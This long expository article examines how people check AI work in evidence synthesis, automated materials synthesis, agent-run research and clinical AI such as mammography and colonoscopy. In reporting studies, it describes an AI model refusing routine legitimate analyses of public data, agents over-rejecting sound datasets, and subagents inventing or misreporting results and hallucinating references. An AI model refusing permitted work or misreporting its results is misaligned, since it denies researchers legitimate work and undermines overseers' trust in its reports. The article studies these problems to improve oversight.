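Some review teams already work this way. For *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, two people independently finished extracting the data before they looked at Claude Sonnet 4.5's output, to reduce the risk from hallucinations (content the model invents). This order gives the strongest check of any arrangement here, but it saves no extraction time, and saving time is why most teams want an LLM. As a compromise, a team could extract the main outcomes before looking at the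 output and let the tool go first on details such as each trial's country. Mathes and colleagues suggested a similar division before LLMs, with double extraction only for the data on which conclusions rest.

### Papers that nobody sees again

Before extracting data, a review team screens the titles and abstracts from its search, often several thousand, and reads the full text of those that look relevant. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* distinguishes between a single screener's wrongful inclusions and wrongful exclusions. A wrongly included paper wastes some time because somebody will read it in full before rejecting it, but no later step recovers a paper that was wrongly excluded.

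LLMs make both mistakes. Gong, Bang and Shin (2026) report in *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* that ChatGPT kept 95% of the relevant abstracts (its sensitivity) in a set of 1,198 from radiology. Another system discards papers that look clearly irrelevant and passes borderline ones to a person. It cut the human workload by 40% and kept over 90% of the relevant papers.

Suppose a search finds 4,000 abstracts, of which 40 are relevant, and an LLM with 95% sensitivity discards 2,000, including two relevant ones. The team can read every paper the LLM kept, and remove all its wrong inclusions, without finding either of the two. If someone checks a random 200 of the discarded abstracts, the chance of finding at least one of them is only 19%, so finding none would be weak evidence that nothing is missing.

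Another way to find lost papers is to check the reference lists of the included articles, as Mathes and colleagues did. This can recover a missed paper if one of those articles cites it. The team can also run the LLM on papers they already know are relevant and see whether it discards any. Neither method helps much with a rarely cited paper that the team has never heard of.

Many tools rank papers instead of discarding them. According to *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS*, people first read the papers that the tool ranks as most relevant. Some teams then screen all the rest by hand, while others set a rule for when to stop. A poor ranking only slows a team that reads everything, but if the team stops after the top 1,000 of 4,000 papers, the tool has in effect excluded the other 3,000, even though a person made every recorded decision.

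It matters which papers a screening tool misses, as well as how many. Gong and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4's sensitivity in data extraction was 75% for English articles and 36% for articles in other languages. If a screening tool has a similar weakness, it will disproportionately miss papers from certain countries, and the pooled result may be biased towards the populations that remain.

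### Finding patients for a trial

In screening patients for a clinical trial, wrongful exclusions are also harder to catch than wrongful inclusions. If an LLM reads medical records and wrongly lists someone as eligible, the trial's staff will normally find out when they check the record or meet the patient. If it wrongly leaves someone out, nobody contacts them, and they lose the chance to take part without knowing it. A coordinator who approves every name on the list therefore controls who enters the trial only among the patients the LLM selected.

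In a randomised comparison published in JAMA in 2025, staff screening for trial eligibility identified eligible patients faster with an LLM's help than manually. Speed matters because many trials struggle to recruit and manual screeners may never reach some of the records. An assisted team could therefore overlook fewer eligible patients than an unassisted one, even if the LLM misses some.

Randomising patients between the two methods can also reveal omissions that checking the list cannot. Suppose researchers randomly divide 2,000 patients into two equal groups, and staff confirm 120 eligible patients in the manual group and 180 in the assisted group (invented numbers). The groups should contain about the same number of eligible people, so the manual method must have missed roughly 60. But the comparison doesn't identify those people or show how many patients both methods overlooked. If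 both tend to miss people with incomplete records, the trial will recruit too few of them under either method.

### Checking a review written by Deep Research

Reviewers can check the results of data extraction and screening one by one. A finished literature review is harder to check, as Ong, Merle and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis* when they asked four AI tools to write one. They chose oculomics, the study of signs in the eye that reveal a person's general health, because they knew the field well. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Deep Research produced the best result. The researchers gave it a detailed prompt and, in some attempts, a list of essential papers, then passed the unedited reviews to experts and non-experts.

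Non-experts struggled to tell the AI-generated review from one written by a human. The experts thought it was sound on the whole, and one said that a mid-tier journal would probably accept it. But they found errors in the text, and Ong and colleagues marked faulty entries in the reference lists. Errors in the text and faulty references need quite different checks.

| Problem in the AI-written review | What a checker would have to do |
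|---|---|
| References to articles that do not exist, some credited to real researchers | Look up each reference |
| Real articles with slightly altered titles | Compare each title with the published one |
| Descriptions of prospective trials that never took place | Search for the trials, having first doubted them |
| A false claim that no AI device for oculomics had regulatory approval | Know of an approved device, or search for one |
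| Passages without citations, especially near the end of longer reviews | Find the evidence from scratch |
| Bias towards open-access articles, because the tool could not read paywalled ones | Repeat the search with access to a library |

A careful research assistant, or software, could do the first two checks without knowing anything about eyes. The next two require someone who can suspect an error in a fluent sentence. Ong and colleagues report that experts could easily identify these factual errors, while the same passages looked harmless to non-experts. Neither group could tell from the text alone that a paywalled article was missing.

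Correcting the references can also leave more serious problems in place. In several passages the tool paraphrased earlier reviews instead of the original studies, so a checker could confirm that a citation exists and supports the sentence, yet still pass on a mistake from the earlier review. Several readers also complained about a lack of synthesis and critical appraisal, which require judging what the literature means and can't be supplied by checking sentences.

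Giving the tool a list of relevant papers reduced the number of invented references, but the tool then returned only a shortened reference list. The tools of October 2026 are considerably better, and some of these errors are presumably rarer. The example is more useful for showing what a checker needs to know than for estimating how often today's systems are wrong.

### What Cochrane and its partners leave to the review team

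The position statement on human oversight of AI comes from Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) also mentions RAISE, draft guidance on the responsible use of AI in evidence synthesis.

A review team that meets the statement's duties of accountability and disclosure must still decide whether people extract outcome data before they see the AI's values, and how many discarded abstracts someone should read. Under Helms Andersen and colleagues' proposal, a tool would replace one of Cochrane's two independent extractors. An error rate measured on other papers, with another model, is only of limited help in deciding whether that is safe.

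*Efficacy and safety of maternal RSV vaccination* is a meta-analysis for which Claude Opus 4.8 checked screening and extraction decisions, did the statistics and drafted text. Its unusually detailed declaration assigns all final judgements on eligibility, data and risk of bias to the single human author, who "takes full responsibility" for the work. The wording suggests that the author decided first and the model checked afterwards, which is the safer order. Readers still can't tell how often the model's checks differed from the author's decisions, or how often the author changed a decision as a result.

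### Short tasks, known answers and motivated checkers

These studies count errors against reference answers that people supply. If a study treats agreement as correctness, or compares screeners with the team's own final list of papers, it misses mistakes that everyone made. The tasks also involve narrow questions, such as whether a report gives a standard deviation. Broader questions, such as whether two trials are similar enough to pool, often have no definite answer. Gong and colleagues report only slight to moderate agreement between LLMs and people on a trial's risk of bias (kappas of 0.16 to 0.43), but some of that disagreement may be reasonable.

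The checkers in these studies probably worked harder than most. Ishikane and colleagues recruited experienced reviewers for a handful of papers each. Gartlehner and colleagues' results are more realistic because they studied real reviews, but their participants belonged to established review teams and were taking part in a study of extraction errors. A doctoral student who has found no errors in the last 300 values has less reason to open the next paper. Gartlehner and colleagues also used versions of Claude that are now several generations old.

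*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* is a protocol for a larger test with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It covers 100 trials with 70 items each, and will also test whether the model can find and correct its own errors. In both arms a person checks values they didn't extract, so the study won't compare checking with independent extraction. But 100 trials is enough work for attention to fade, and the researchers could look for this by comparing the errors that checkers miss in the first ten trials with those they miss in the last ten. To separate reviewing from deciding, they would need another group who write down their own values before seeing Claude's.

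## Case reports from research done largely by AI

When an AI system has carried out most of a study, someone has to judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, not just whether each extracted value is right, and there is usually no reference answer. Specialists have done this publicly for only a few projects. One of the best documented cases comes from materials science, where the dispute was about how to read a graph.

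### What was in the powder?

The A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic compounds in powder form. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that it made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. They had taken the targets from databases of computed crystal structures, and they knew of no earlier reports of synthesis for 52 of them.

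AI and robots did nearly all the rest of the work. One model proposed recipes by analogy with published ones, and another chose the temperature. Robots mixed the ingredients, heated them, ground the product and measured it with X-rays. Two more models then identified the compounds in the powder and their proportions. If the target made up less than half of the powder, the system could try another recipe, and it tried 355 in all. The researchers chose the targets and the 50% threshold, made two more compounds by regrinding and reheating failed samples by hand, and decided what to claim in the paper.

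The claim depended on the X-ray step. When X-rays hit a powdered crystal, they scatter strongly at certain angles, so the measured pattern has peaks. The positions and heights of the peaks depend on how the atoms are arranged. To identify a compound, a chemist proposes a crystal structure, calculates the pattern it would give, and adjusts the details until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. This is called Rietveld refinement, and the A-Lab did it automatically. For the target compounds, the calculated pattern came from a computed structure, because nobody had measured a real sample.

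Different structures can give almost the same pattern, so a good match doesn't prove what is in the powder. The chemist also has to check whether a known material, or a mixture of several, would fit the pattern equally well. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the A-Lab paper had not ruled out such explanations, and that the laboratory had discovered no new materials.

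One of their examples is Mg₃NiO₄, a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen. The predicted crystal is ordered, meaning that each metal has its own positions. In a disordered crystal, the two metals share the same positions at random. The ordered crystal should produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but the A-Lab's pattern has no such peak.

Chemists have also long known that magnesium oxide and nickel oxide form disordered mixtures in any proportion, and that the crystal's repeating unit shrinks steadily as nickel replaces magnesium. The unit is 4.214 ångströms long in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide. In the A-Lab's sample it is 4.203, about a quarter of the way from the first to the second, as expected for a disordered mixture with three magnesium atoms to each nickel atom. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had made this familiar mixture. The arithmetic is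 quick, but only someone who knew about the mixtures would think to do it.

They found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 compounds that the paper had classed as full successes. The right-hand column below lists what a checker would have needed to notice each problem.

| Problem | Compounds affected | What a checker needed |
|---|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits so badly that it proves nothing | 18 | Basic training in reading diffraction patterns |
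| The structure used for the fit is not the one predicted | 8 | The supplementary files, and time to compare them |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered, and a disordered version is already known | 24 | Knowledge of disorder and of related compounds |
| The compound was already in the main database of crystal structures | 3 | A database search |

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, raised the problems on social media soon after the paper appeared, and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University offered to work with him on a full analysis. Palgrave told Chemistry World (2024) that the automated refinement was "completely novice human level". Anyone with ordinary training who looked at the plots could therefore have seen much of what was wrong, yet the paper had passed peer review at *Nature*.

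The disorder was harder to spot. Five of the claimed compounds were oxides of lead, antimony and a third metal, and chemists had described disordered versions of them in the 1980s. For the compound containing tin, the ordered and disordered crystals would give almost identical X-ray diffraction patterns, so even a perfect refinement could not have shown which one the A-Lab had made. Someone had to recognise that the claim needed a different kind of measurement.

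Gerbrand Ceder, one of the laboratory's leaders, replied in December 2023 with further data that he argued confirmed the compounds. He accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. This is a reasonable defence of the A-Lab as engineering. It is a weaker defence of the claim of 41 novel compounds, because that claim needed an interpretation of the patterns good enough to support it, whether a person or a machine did the work.

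In a formal correction published in 2026, *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported that they had reanalysed the patterns by hand and that reviewers had assessed the result. The team upheld 36 of 40 successes, classed the other four as inconclusive, and removed one more compound because it had been in the system's training data by mistake. They also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and the word no longer appears in the title. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the amended total as 36 compounds from 57 targets.

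The team thus conceded the point about novelty but mostly stood by its identifications. The critics had found faults with nearly all of those too, and part of the disagreement may be about what counts as making the target. A disordered powder of magnesium, nickel and oxygen in the right proportions counts as a success only if the target is defined by its composition, without the predicted ordering. The critics' own fits aren't conclusive either. They had to reconstruct the measurements from published plots, and they say others could improve on their results.

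The mistake resembles the one in the blood-pressure example, where the researcher checked that a number matched the report but not whether it was the right number. The A-Lab's software found a match with the expected pattern, and the critics asked what else could have produced that match.

Researchers elsewhere have had similar trouble. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) describes a later project that made 7 of 16 targets, six of which had reportedly been made before. It advises that judging disorder from this kind of X-ray data requires fitting both an ordered and a disordered model. *Dara* (2025) presents software that tests several possible readings of a pattern, which would help with ambiguous cases. Few developers seem to check for novelty. Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined, mostly in computational research, only 38% came with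 an account of how novelty had been checked.

Leonel and colleagues describe social media's role in the A-Lab dispute as a form of real-time peer review. Such review depends on a specialist happening to take an interest and on the data being public enough to dispute.

### Graders who had already done the work

The A-Lab's critics disputed facts about powders, but judging the quality of research involves more than facts. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) closely observed AI agents attempting that kind of open-ended work. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had researchers who wrote the paper grade the result. The agents could not look up the answers because the papers were not yet public.

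One question was about the personas that LLMs adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect changes in the kind of data that a certain type of prediction model receives. Hospitals face a version of this problem when a new laboratory test replaces the one a model was built on. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for use of the model and a separate allowance for computing.

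The humans set the questions and budgets without hinting at promising approaches. During the runs they fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. The agents did everything else, including reviewing the literature, repairing faulty computing environments, running hundreds of experiments and writing code to reproduce every result. They did not get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted before the experiment that they would.

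Both papers still failed. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the paper on personas scored 2 and the one on changing data scored 1. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, found the choice of experiments bizarre and thought the agent had selected its results after the fact. The personality traits it tested appeared hand-picked, and one of its measures might have been circular. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on changing data, objected mainly to its reasoning. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. A medical researcher would make the same mistake by testing six blood proteins for early signs of a cancer, finding nothing, and concluding that no blood test could detect it.

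The graders considered the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents dropped those ideas after small tests that could not have shown whether they worked. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within the first 14 hours of a 120-hour run and never returned to the search. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

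AI reviewers also criticised the agents' drafts over many rounds and found many of the faults that the experts later found. The agent's own final review of the second paper included the objection that six unsuccessful statistics do not prove that nothing would work. But such objections appeared in a long list with minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed to start again. Africa and Nguyen judged which faults were fatal.

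It is too early to rely on the AI reviewers to reject papers, even though they never recommended acceptance in the agents' self-reviews. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. In terms of the earlier review formula, the experiment gives some idea of how often these reviewers catch a bad paper, but no idea of how often they would reject a good one. One external AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendation too much weight.

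Simple checks also failed. Despite explicit instructions about length, both papers ran onto a tenth page, and the conference would have rejected them without review for exceeding its nine-page limit. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case. The difference may be that the instructions assigned an agent to look for invented results at each step, while the page limit was one rule among many in a run that lasted days.

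Africa and Nguyen were exceptionally well prepared to find what was wrong because they had spent months on the same questions. A scientist who delegates a question to save those months wouldn't have that preparation, but the authorship rules would still hold her responsible for the paper. Ordinary peer review might not catch the errors she misses. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run.

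The graders' familiarity may also have biased them. They helped to write the evaluation, knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the team are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and have released the reviews and many of the underlying materials so that others can judge. They also repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software. The new agent used a real dataset, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial changes, but it spent its whole model budget in just over two days and showed nearly all the same weaknesses.

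### Checking an agent's biology

Both of these cases come from outside biomedicine. In biomedical research, an agent may have to decide whether a gene signal is real or comes from contamination in the sample. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 203 tasks of this sort, using public datasets from genetics and other life sciences. It is a benchmark with planted problems, so it is closer to the experiments with radiologists than to a case report, but it does separate the stages of a study.

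| Stage | What the agent had to do | Perfect scores | Best model's average, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data checking | Find defects in a dataset, or accept it if sound | 60.8% | 86.1 |
| Analysis | Run an analysis despite confounding or unsuitable tools | 34.2% | 81.7 |
| Hypotheses | Propose and defend an explanation of the evidence | 0.6% | 72.8 |

The fall from 60.8% to 0.6% exaggerates the difference between the stages, because a hypothesis earns full marks only if it is faithful to the evidence, well reasoned and novel, and graders rarely give full marks on all three. The average scores fall much less. An LLM first scored the hypotheses, though the researchers reviewed each response. Nobody tested any of the hypotheses in a laboratory.

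One of the analysis tasks shows why this stage is hard to check. The agent has to find the regions of DNA that carry a certain chemical mark, which tends to cover long stretches. The usual software looks for narrow peaks by default. With that setting, it runs without an error and returns a result that looks complete, but it breaks the long stretches into fragments and underestimates how much DNA is marked. Rerunning the script would reproduce the mistake. To catch it, a reviewer would have to know that this mark tends to cover long stretches, or at least ask why the agent chose that setting.

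Agents often noticed a problem but took too little account of it in their conclusions. In 425 evaluations, an agent earned full credit for recognising a planted problem in the analysis, but in 126 of these (30%) it received only half credit for how well its conclusions reflected the reliability of the results. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment did much the same with their reviewers' objections. In both cases, the agent's output already contained the information that should have changed the conclusion. A reviewer can therefore learn a good deal by listing every problem mentioned in an agent's log and checking how the agent handled each one in the final report. This is much quicker than repeating the analysis, but the reviewer still needs to know which problems matter.

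The agents were also too cautious, accepting datasets that had nothing wrong with them only 30% of the time. Claude Opus 5 accepted five of eight such datasets, and GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest overall score, accepted one. A laboratory that let such an agent clean its data could lose good measurements and, as with papers discarded in a literature search, would find out only by checking what the agent had rejected.

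A model's results on one task were a poor guide to its results on another. GLM-5.3 averaged 100 on checking protein data and 3.5 on analysing experiments that switch genes off. In statistical genetics, the models averaged 77 on locating regions associated with a disease and 33 on linking predicted gene activity to disease. A researcher who has watched an agent do one kind of analysis well for a month has therefore learned little about whether to trust it with another.

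### When a model refuses the task

Huang and colleagues also tried a ninth model, Claude Fable 5, but could not rank it because it refused so many tasks. It answered 108 of the 181 tasks on data and analysis and 2 of the 22 on hypotheses. The refused tasks were routine analyses of public data, including four that all eight other models had solved perfectly. Difficulty did not explain which tasks it refused, and the researchers could not determine what did. They have applied to a programme in which Anthropic, the model's developer, gives verified research organisations access under safeguards designed for the life sciences.

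Kirgis and colleagues had a related difficulty. They wanted to test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, but Anthropic had deliberately limited what the model could do in advanced AI research.

Both groups were evaluating models, and neither lost a tool that its daily work depended on. Their reports show that a leading model can be unavailable for legitimate research, but they don't show how losing one halfway through a study would affect a laboratory. The effect would depend on the alternatives. Huang and colleagues simulated one alternative by passing every task that Fable refused to Claude Opus 5. The combination scored 74.9 overall, almost the same as Opus alone (75.6). A group with a second model might therefore lose very little, at least on tasks like these.

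If one model refuses a task, switching to a second lets the work continue even if no one in the group can do it. If every available system refused, or the group's data agreement allowed only the one that had refused, the researchers would have to do the work without AI. A refusal is at least obvious immediately, whereas the mistaken identifications in the A-Lab's results were published before outsiders noticed them.

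### Counting failures

The A-Lab case is a detailed example of how a conclusion can be wrong even when the robots, recipes and software all work as designed, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Palgrave looked closely at the paper because it made a striking claim in a famous journal, and he could dispute the results because the measurements were published. A modest claim in a minor journal, published without data, might contain the same mistakes and never get a specialist's attention.

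Selective reporting can also hide failures. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can generate many papers cheaply, submit them all, and report only the ones that reviewers accept. Their own experiment avoids this because they chose the questions before they knew how the agents would do. But it included only two papers. If agents produced an acceptable paper half the time, both would still fail in one such experiment out of four.

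DISCERN does provide rates, but they have the same limits as those from other experiments with planted errors, and real datasets may contain defects that its designers didn't think to include. Chemists also misread diffraction patterns, and none of the three projects gave comparable tasks to human researchers working without AI, so the projects can't show whether people would have made fewer mistakes.

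In each of these cases, the people who found the errors knew the field well enough to do the work themselves. The cases don't show that specialists will catch what AI systems get wrong, because there would have been no case to report if nobody with that knowledge had examined the results.

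## Clinics that adopted AI: results with it and skill without it

Hospitals that use AI on thousands of patients can measure how often it helps or harms, which case reports can't show. Most of their data covers how doctors perform with AI. Far fewer hospitals have checked how well the same doctors can still perform without it.

### Breast screening with one radiologist instead of two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial used AI to choose which mammograms needed two readers. It randomised 105,934 women, and The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the final analysis included 53,043 women screened with AI and 52,872 screened without it. In the AI group, a commercial system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those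 that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

Sánchez collects the results from the trial's separate publications. An interval cancer is one detected between screening rounds, after a screening that found nothing.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
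| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If the trial counted workload in readings, nearly nine in ten mammograms in the AI group had a single reader.

The mammography trial showed that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse than reading without AI on interval cancers, as it was designed to do. It did not establish the 12% reduction in later diagnoses that AusDoc's headline and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* both attribute to AI. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

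Screening with AI found about 75 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only about 11, so most of the additional cancers would probably have gone undetected until the next screening round or later. Some may have been dangerous tumours caught early, and others may never have caused harm. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so its results don't show how many were of each kind.

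A radiologist still looked at every mammogram and decided whether the woman needed further tests, but the AI score determined how many radiologists looked. A woman with a score of 9 had no second reading that might have caught a mistake. The ten NHS readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment found far fewer of the cancers that their AI product had missed. The same thing may have happened to some women in Sweden, though if so, the gains elsewhere outweighed it.

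Other systems make a diagnosis without a specialist judging the image. Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which software diagnosed eye disease with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%. Neither trial was designed to measure whether using AI changed doctors' own reading of images. The best evidence on that comes from colonoscopy.

### Finding more adenomas

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the colon and inspects the lining while withdrawing the camera. The doctor is mainly looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer and that the doctor can usually remove on the spot. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop colorectal cancer later, so hospitals use the rate to judge quality. AI systems for colonoscopy analyse the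 video live and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% in a trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, and from 20.3% to 29.1% in a trial of 1,058 patients by Wang and colleagues. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 44 trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which the pooled rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it.

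The benefit of AI seems to shrink where doctors already have high detection rates. A trial of 1,399 people in *Late-breaking trials in IBD* found detection rates of 54.7% with AI and 53.9% without. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* reports a similar result, with some benefit for junior doctors. When Zhou's hospital, Stanford, tried a system for three months, the detection rate was 40.1% with it and 41.8% without, and the endoscopy unit stopped using it. Less experienced doctors gain more reliably. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five trials and finds an increase in detection of about 7 percentage points.

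Most of the additional adenomas are small, and many small adenomas never become cancers. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that doctors using AI also remove 11% to 39% more polyps that turn out to be harmless, and that no randomised trial has yet shown fewer colorectal cancers or deaths with AI. The American Gastroenterological Association drafted a guideline in favour of AI, but changed it after public comments and now makes no recommendation either way, according to UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*.

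### Four Polish centres before and after

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, measured doctors' detection rates when AI was off. They could do this because four Polish endoscopy centres had joined a trial that switched AI on for some days and off for others. The centres started using AI between late November and mid-December 2021. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those done on AI-off days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the start to give doctors time to get used to the system.

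Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been in practice for an average of nearly 28 years. Before the clinics adopted AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In colonoscopies done without AI after its adoption, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

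Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences between the two groups of patients in sex, age (60 or older versus younger), and alarm symptoms such as bleeding. Their model also gave each endoscopist a separate baseline. After adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the clinics adopted AI (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89). The unadjusted odds ratio was 0.70, so the measured differences explain almost none of the fall.

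The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. In patients with at least one detected adenoma, they found as many per patient as before. Overall detection fell because they found no adenomas in a larger share of patients, and the adenomas they missed were probably mostly small.

None of the endoscopists could easily have noticed this decline. On average, each did about 40 colonoscopies without AI in each period. About 11 of those 40 patients would have a detected adenoma at the earlier rate, and about nine at the later rate. A doctor would attribute a difference of two patients in three months to chance, and for any single doctor that might well be the right explanation.

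### What else changed that winter

On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme for most of the year. The centres used the freed capacity to examine patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that doctors could have found fewer adenomas simply because they were busier and more tired. This is possible, but the doctors may not have been much busier overall, since the new patients replaced screening appointments that the study didn't count.

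The suspension may have had more effect on which patients came. People who had waited months for an examination may have differed from the autumn's patients in ways that nobody recorded. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 35% of patients before and 40% after. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the later group included more men and more sedated patients, which should have raised detection. But the later patients were slightly younger (median age 59, down from 62), which should have lowered it. Doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones. An adjustment that divides patients only at 60 can miss part of such a strong age effect.

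A seasonal effect is harder to rule out, because one period was mostly autumn and the other mostly winter, with no earlier year for comparison. Zhou adds that the paper doesn't make clear whether the later patients who had a colonoscopy without AI were selected purely at random. Budzyń and colleagues say the system switched itself on or off by date. Staff who knew the schedule could in principle have booked certain patients on certain days, though nothing suggests they did.

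After the clinics adopted AI, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% they had achieved before. In another trial, the same device raised detection by about a fifth. A similar increase would have taken these doctors from 28% to about 34%. Something seems to have lowered detection whether the AI was on or off. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become less attentive in general. The study can't distinguish the two.

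Budzyń and colleagues use the same numbers to question earlier trials. They argue that if using AI makes doctors perform worse without it, trials that compare days with AI to days without it exaggerate its benefit, because the doctors' unaided performance has already declined. Zhou replies that this depends on whether doctors in the comparison groups had used AI before, which someone would need to check for each trial.

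Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. At one, the rate dropped by 12 percentage points from 39.7%. In UCSF CODEX's commentary, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique takes this as a sign that the best performers have the most to lose. Budzyń and colleagues mention another explanation, regression to the mean. A centre whose rate is unusually high in one three-month period has probably had some luck, and its next result will tend to be lower even if nothing has changed.

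The study most needed a comparison group of similar centres that did not adopt AI. If their detection rates had also fallen that winter, something other than AI would probably have been the cause.

### The letters and the reply

Most people who published letters about the finding accepted it and argued about what it meant. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the paper, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that the doctors may have reallocated their skill. If a tool reliably spots polyps, a doctor may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the folds of the colon or judging which growths matter. They consider this harmless as long as the institution preserves the abilities doctors need when the AI fails or misleads them.

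Budzyń and colleagues' data provide little support for this suggestion, though it is plausible. Better exposure of the colon should have helped on AI-off days too. The researchers also had no record of how long doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which might have shown whether they were inspecting less carefully.

In a letter printed alongside the one by van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry about how doctors search when AI is on. They cite an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen with AI, as if they were waiting for a box to appear. They are particularly concerned about serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can become cancerous, which AI may do little to help doctors find. The Polish detection rate did not include these lesions.

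In their published reply, Budzyń and two of his co-authors agree that the loss could be greater for serrated lesions and that less experienced doctors need separate study. They describe their work as a source of hypotheses and call for trials "to determine whether this effect is genuine". Much of the coverage is considerably less cautious. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), published in *Nature*, presents the study as showing how quickly AI can erode human abilities, though it also quotes co-author Yuichi Mori saying that more studies are needed to confirm the finding.

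### A Norwegian trial and a Japanese one

Two weeks before that article appeared, a larger study had failed to find the effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Mori worked on both studies. Each doctor aimed for at least 100 colonoscopies before using AI, 100 with it, and 100 after the researchers removed it. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

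Okumura, Kudo and colleagues had already reported on three years at a Japanese hospital with AI in half of its endoscopy rooms (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, 2025). They compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 without, matched on patient characteristics. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53.

| Study | Endoscopists | When they worked without AI | Detection without AI |
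|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19, experienced | On AI-off days, while using AI on others | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Okumura and colleagues | 53, no novices | In rooms without AI, over three years | Did not decline |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6, experienced | After AI was gone | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
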